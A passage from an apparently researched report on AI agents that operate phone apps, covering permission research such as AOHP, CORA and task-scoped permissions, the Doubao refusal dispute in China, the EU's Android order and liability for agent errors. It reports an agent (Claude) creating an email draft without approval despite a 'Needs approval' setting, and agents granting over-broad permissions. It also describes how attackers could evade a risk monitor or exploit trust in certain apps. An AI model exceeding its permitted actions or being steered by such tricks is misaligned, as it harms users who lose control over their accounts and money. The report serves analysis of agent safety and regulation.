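Ordinary apps would be a harder test because AOHP has to detect sensitive fields itself where developers haven't labelled them. It can recognise a card number fairly easily, but a line about planned redundancies in meeting notes looks like any other sentence.

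The redesign also helped the agent complete more of its work. Across 30 tasks, the open-source agent OpenClaw averaged a completion rate of 75.6% on AOHP and 54.4% on standard Android, including credit for partly finished tasks. This suggests that an operating system can improve both protection and usefulness when it gives agents better ways to use apps.

### Choosing when to ask the user

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, when an agent should stop for confirmation. One model gives each proposed step a risk score between 0 and 1, and steps that score at or below a threshold go ahead. For riskier steps, another model recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or stopping.

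To set the threshold, CORA uses *n* earlier steps that have already been labelled as harmful or harmless. It chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(harmful steps at or below the threshold + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the share of harmful steps the user is prepared to tolerate. With 999 labelled steps and a tolerance of 1%, no more than nine harmful steps may fall at or below the threshold.

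This limits harm on average, as long as the steps on the user's phone resemble the labelled ones. An attacker can break that assumption by writing new text to get a low risk score. The limit also covers single steps rather than whole tasks. If 1% of steps were harmful and errors were independent, about 24% of 27-step tasks would contain at least one harmful step.

CORA did not clearly reduce harm on 150 tasks with harmful elements. It executed harmful steps at a rate of 4.37%, slightly above the 3.58% of the unguarded AutoGLM agent. On a second measure, which averages the harm differently, CORA's rate was lower, at 5.34% compared with 6.42%. CORA was much better at choosing when to intervene, scoring 85.3% compared with 39.6% for AutoGLM alone on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary interventions.

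CORA rarely interrupted harmless tasks in Feng and colleagues' own test, where its unnecessary intervention rate was 0.42%, but it wrongly flagged 54% of safe cases on MobileRisk, a test from another research group. CORA may therefore help developers decide when an agent should ask for confirmation, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it makes a phone agent safer overall.

### The limits are hard to infer

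People often make vague requests, so any system that derives permissions from them will sometimes guess wrong. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often this happened in 100 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions. A small model trained to choose permissions withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 11% and 42%.

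Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, Noyan's full system removed 84% of the access, weighted by risk, including some that the tasks needed. Limits based only on the employee's department removed 28%. Noyan had set a target in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, but no version that met his standard for precision achieved this. Phone requests may be harder still, because a request like "rebook my taxi" contains less detail than many written work instructions.

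Agents are a poor choice for extending permissions that turn out to be too narrow, according to *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), which tested four models with permission requests that appeared during Android tasks. During a calendar task, the models granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it seemed to come from the calendar app, but never granted an otherwise identical request from a music app. Some suspicion of the music app is reasonable, but a malicious app could exploit this difference by imitating the calendar app.

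The design of a permission page can also influence how much access an agent grants. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) tested three agents in a web app where they had to choose permissions. When the page highlighted and preselected the broad option, the agents completed 98–100% of the tasks but chose the narrowest sufficient permission only 12–40% of the time. A test that counted only completed tasks would have missed this problem. The agent using GPT-6 Luna did best, choosing the narrowest sufficient permission 40% of the time.

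Wang and colleagues had more success when a separate model checked each choice. It read the options as text without seeing the page, and the two models reconsidered if they disagreed. This raised the share of correct permissions to 96–100% and barely reduced the number of completed tasks. They tested the method in a purpose-built web app, so it still needs testing on phones and against planted text.

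The user could extend the permission instead, but would then get more permission requests. At Noyan's rate of 21%, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would get about two extra requests daily.

### Apps must cooperate, and useful steps get blocked

A rule that allows an agent to move a meeting but not delete one works only if the phone can distinguish the two actions. With screen automation, the software detects a tap at a certain position and has to work out what the tap will do. Aura avoids this problem by requiring apps to provide and register their own agents. AOHP can work with existing apps, but it relies partly on developers' labels. Zhao and colleagues say it needs better support for apps that draw their screens in unusual ways or resist automation.

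Strict limits can also block legitimate steps. Aura's checking model blocked one in one of the 35 low-risk tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test, a checker with a fixed policy reduced the share of tasks one older model completed on neutral permission pages from 96% to 76%.

Some of these failures come from the principle itself. Suppose the client asks visitors, in the invitation, to email reception for an entry pass. The user would probably want the agent to send this email but never mentioned it, and reception isn't on the attendee list. A task-scoped permission would block the email, just as it would block one that an attacker requested. The agent could ask the user, which is slightly less convenient but much safer than letting the invitation extend the permission.

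### Has any phone adopted these designs?

None of the AgentSentry, Aura, AOHP and CORA papers reports that a phone maker has adopted its design. Current phones have some parts of these designs. Android restricts each Gemini session to chosen apps, and Apple's risk check runs outside the model. But neither Google nor Apple describes a permission that limits the agent to the messages, events and bookings one task requires and expires when the task ends.

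The gap between research and products extends beyond phones. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 permission designs from research and tried five commercial agents in chatbots, browsers and desktop software. They looked for designs that demand little effort from the user, state their rules formally and enforce them predictably. None of the 21 fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

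The commercial agents mostly either asked the user for approval often or relied on another model to approve actions, leaving the user little control. In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had set that tool to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner tried these products in May and June 2026, so the products may behave differently now.

The commercial product closest to these designs is probably Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which checks an agent's proposed actions. It is made for organisations, which can employ someone to write and maintain the rules. A phone owner would need the system to produce good rules from a request like "rebook my taxi".

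## Can apps, banks and regulators refuse or require an agent's access?

Even if the user consents, an app maker can refuse to let an agent operate its app. By mid-October 2026, 155 Chinese apps had refused ByteDance's Doubao agent. Regulators, however, can require access. The European Commission has ordered Google to give rival assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and nearly all of those features must be open by August 2027.

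Other companies have a say in an agent's access partly because they can lose money. A bank may have to refund a payment its customer never approved, so it has good reason to care whether the customer or an agent is operating its app.

### How the Doubao dispute unfolded

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025, at 3,499 yuan (about $495), for developers and people in the industry. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes a demonstration video in which Doubao compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants, all through the apps' screens.

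By 4 December, users were reporting that WeChat logged them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed instructions to switch the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked the agent too. WeChat told Yicai Global that it had done nothing deliberate and that its existing security controls may have reacted.

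ByteDance made some concessions on 5 December, further limiting the agent in banking and payment apps, suspending it in some competitive games and restricting its use for collecting points and rewards, China Daily reported. ByteDance also asked for clearer rules instead of blanket refusals.

Those limits eased the conflict but did not produce a common standard, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 极客公园. ByteDance proposed its own standard, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), on 14 September 2026, when it released the consumer version of the agent. Under SAEP, a developer can allow or refuse the agent for a whole app, a page or a type of action.

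For the first 30 days, Doubao did not operate other companies' apps unless those companies had agreed. A 每日经济新闻 reporter tried the new Nubia NaviX Ultra for *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) on 16 September, the day it went on sale. Doubao could not post, order food or shop in apps such as WeChat, Meituan and Taobao, but it could use ByteDance's own products.

Since 14 October, ByteDance has treated developers that haven't refused access as having consented. It is gradually letting the agent into their apps, according to how risky it considers each one. Doubao may therefore operate the app of a small developer that has never heard of SAEP. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

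The list of refusals reached 155 apps that evening. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) gives the breakdown.

| Company | Apps refusing Doubao | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the map app Amap |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | The company's short-video platform |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | The company's food delivery app |
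| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | Home security apps |
| Others | 34 | Several banks, the three big telecom operators, DeepSeek, Kimi |

Owners can still use these apps by hand. But an app that reacts to the agent's presence on the phone, even when the agent is idle, can lock the owner out too. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra users reported that Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. The Doubao team said its agent had not interacted with the game, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). The cause was still unconfirmed three weeks later.

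### Fraud risk or commercial territory?

Both motives are plausible, and they fit different apps. ByteDance's list gives no reasons, but *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) sets out the likely ones. Banks have strict rules on identity and transfers, shopping companies worry about fake orders and disputed refunds, social apps hold private messages, and game companies have to stop cheating. The videos of bank balances appearing on users' other devices must have added to the banks' concern.

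Competition seems a better explanation than fraud for the chatbots on the list. DeepSeek and Kimi don't hold people's savings, but they compete with Doubao and could become mere tools for it if they let it operate them. Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan account for 114 of the 155 refusals, which looks more like company policy than a separate risk assessment for each app. An agent that compares prices also skips the adverts and recommendations that shopping apps are paid to show. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University quoted by Sacks, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

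ByteDance has commercial interests too, since it owns the shopping business on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some Chinese proposals would use competition law to stop Doubao from steering users there.

The legal disagreement is over whose permission an agent needs. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that an agent using an app with the user's explicit authorisation lawfully expresses that user's wishes, provided it follows personal data rules. Amazon took the opposite view in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, alleging that the company's browser agent, which shops for users, broke Amazon's terms of service. Perplexity replied that people have the right to use AI tools of their choice.

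A refusal can protect both customers and a company's profits, so the motive alone doesn't show whether it is justified. Whether the app offers agents safer access is also relevant. Alipay, for instance, has a portal through which AI agents can reach services such as food delivery. A company that blocks screen automation has a stronger security argument if it offers suitable functions to any competent agent than if it offers no alternative.

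### Why a bank needs to know who is tapping

Malware such as TZRat lets a criminal watch and control a victim's phone, so automated tapping is a useful warning sign for a bank, but a legitimate agent can also tap automatically. Sacks reports that banks could not tell Doubao's taps from the owner's.

Suppose a bank handles a million app sessions a day, and malware controls 100 of them. If the bank could detect automation perfectly and no customers used agents, all 100 alerts would be attacks. If legitimate agents ran 1% of sessions, the bank would get about 10,100 alerts for the same 100 attacks. It could block all of those sessions and anger thousands of customers, or relax the check and let more thieves through.

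A verifiable agent identity would let the bank separate declared agents from everything else. It could work like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the bank or with an organisation the bank trusts.
2. When the agent opens the banking app, the phone sends a signed statement naming the agent, the customer and the permitted task. The signing key sits in protected hardware that other apps can't read.
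3. The bank checks the signature and applies its own limits, such as allowing the agent to read a balance but not to add a payee.
4. For anything beyond those limits, the customer has to approve the step directly with the bank.

The bank could then keep blocking undeclared automation and would have a record if a customer later disputed a payment. Aura, the research design tested against Doubao, uses signed credentials of this kind, and OAuth's delegation extension can identify both the agent and the user when the agent connects through a programming interface. Ordinary screen automation carries no such credentials, so the phone's operating system would have to supply them.

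A signature proves which agent acted, but not that the customer wanted the action. If planted text misleads a registered agent, its requests will carry a valid signature, so the bank still needs limits and confirmations. An app could use the signature to turn away a competitor's agent while admitting its own.

### China's rules are still taking shape

An industry committee on cloud computing and open source published guidelines on the day the M153 launched. They bar agents from imitating a user to get around an app's verification checks, Yicai Global reported. The committee also favours dual authorisation, in which both the user and the app agree to the agent's access, but acknowledges that a robust system for this will take time.

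By March 2026, a financial technology alliance had followed with recommendations on how financial firms should use agents and handle the data. Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to step in.

The NaviX Ultra was the first agent phone in China to complete the whole official process, from registering its AI model to getting approval to connect to phone networks, according to the state broadcaster's report *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (央视新闻, 2026). Those approvals evidently don't require apps to give the agent access.

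The broadcaster compares SAEP with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website search engines should not crawl. Robots.txt began as a voluntary proposal and became an industry standard. SAEP is at an earlier stage and binds Doubao only because ByteDance says it will comply. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, said in the broadcaster's report that regulators still needed to provide guidance before SAEP could become an industry standard.

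SAEP also can't stop a dishonest agent from ignoring an app's refusal. Apps will therefore keep their own technical defences, which may still catch honest agents by mistake.

### What Google must open in Europe

The European Commission's order addresses the opposite problem, a phone operating system that gives its developer's own assistant better access than competing assistants. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own services. Under the DMA, the Commission specified on 16 July 2026 how Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services, free of charge and on other manufacturers' phones too. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device.

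According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features to assistants that meet privacy and security standards.

| Restricted feature | What a certified assistant could do | Who must agree, as the Commission describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | The user |
| Structured integration | Call functions that apps offer, such as sending a message | The user and the app |
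| System integration | Change phone settings | The user |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | The user and the app |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents and location to make suggestions | The user |

The row for screen automation does not include the app's agreement. A European taxi company could decline to offer rival assistants a booking function, but those assistants might still book by tapping through its app if the user consented. The Commission's approach is closer to Liu's view of user consent than to China's dual authorisation.

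Live input from the microphone, camera and screen is not on the restricted list. Rival assistants will get it under the same user-consent terms as Google's own services, so the user's choice of assistant will matter a lot.

Google has to meet these deadlines:

- **1 February 2027:** publish draft terms for certifying assistants.
- **1 May 2027:** publish the final terms and start taking applications, with a decision on each within four weeks.
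- **1 August 2027:** open the features in Android 18.
- **1 August 2028:** let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Google objected on the day of the decision in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, arguing that phone makers already vet the assistants that get powerful permissions, and that the order would give outside apps those permissions without that vetting. Apple (2026) had made a similar complaint about the April draft, warning of "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Both companies would rather not open their systems to competitors, but a badly defended assistant with screen automation could still expose every app the user lets it operate.

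The Commission says the order includes "robust safeguards". Independent organisations as well as Google will certify assistants, users must consent to the access, and the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply. Google's preferred safeguard also has gaps, since DARKNAVY found ways to misuse Doubao even though it got its permissions through a phone maker.

Much depends on how strict certification will be. An assistant will have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, but that wording doesn't set a pass mark. A certificate based only on tests with ready-made attacks could be badly misleading, since adaptive attacks worked far more often in Jin and colleagues' phone tests. The model behind an assistant may also change soon after the assistant is certified.

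The same analysis points out that certification gives Google considerable power over its competitors. Google will write the criteria, approve the outside certifiers and be able to suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. Temporary suspension makes sense for security because an attack can spread faster than a regulator can respond, but Google could also use it to keep out a rival. The analysis criticises the order for leaving the standard of evidence vague.

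On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google argues Android is already open to other services. Under EU law, a challenge doesn't by itself suspend a decision, so Google must keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines unless the court orders otherwise.

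### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

Google's terms hold users responsible for what Gemini does, but they are a contract between the user and Google, so they don't cancel the user's rights against a bank or a shop. A court in the EU can also disregard a standard contract term that is unfair to consumers.

How the law treats a payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. Legislators wrote these rules with people and stolen cards in mind, so the entries for agents below give the most likely readings, and a court might disagree.

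| What happened | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a payment, but the agent had chosen the wrong item | The user's loss, unless the seller must take the item back | The user's loss, unless the seller allows returns |
| The agent paid without asking, using access the user had given it | Disputed, and the bank would have to show that the user consented | Possibly the user's loss, especially from a bank account |
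| A thief used stolen payment details | The bank refunds it, but the user may lose up to €50, or everything after gross negligence | At most $50 on a credit card; more from a bank account if the user reports it late |

In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank's record that someone used a card correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment. A user who gave an agent "always allow" access would be in a weaker position, because the bank could argue that the user had consented to later payments or had been grossly negligent in sharing access.

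EU banks must also ask for two forms of identification for many online payments and tie the approval to the amount and the recipient. This check runs outside the agent, so it gives the customer a chance to notice a payee that an attacker has inserted. But small payments, including most taxi fares and takeaway meals, are often exempt.

US rules for bank accounts and debit cards are less favourable to a customer who has given someone else access. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers, a customer who authorises a relative or co-worker to make payments is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The commentary is about people, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat an AI agent or its provider the same way. If a court did, the user would be liable for the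 agent's overspending until they notified the bank.

Consumer law gives little help with the purchases that phone agents make most readily. Gemini's automation, for example, started with ride and food apps. EU shoppers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days for any reason, but this right doesn't cover taxi rides or perishable food. The US has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase.

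A user can't get out of a purchase just because software made it. Since 2000, US federal law has recognised contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Most states let customers undo their own mistakes in some circumstances, when a seller's automated system gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule was meant for someone mistyping an order on a website, and it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the customer's own agent.

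In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its own website chatbot had given a passenger. A phone agent acts for the buyer rather than the seller, so the ruling gives no obvious reason for a shop to pay for the agent's mistake.

A user might instead seek compensation from the agent's maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A user could therefore claim for family photos that an agent destroyed, but not for the cost of a flight it booked by mistake.
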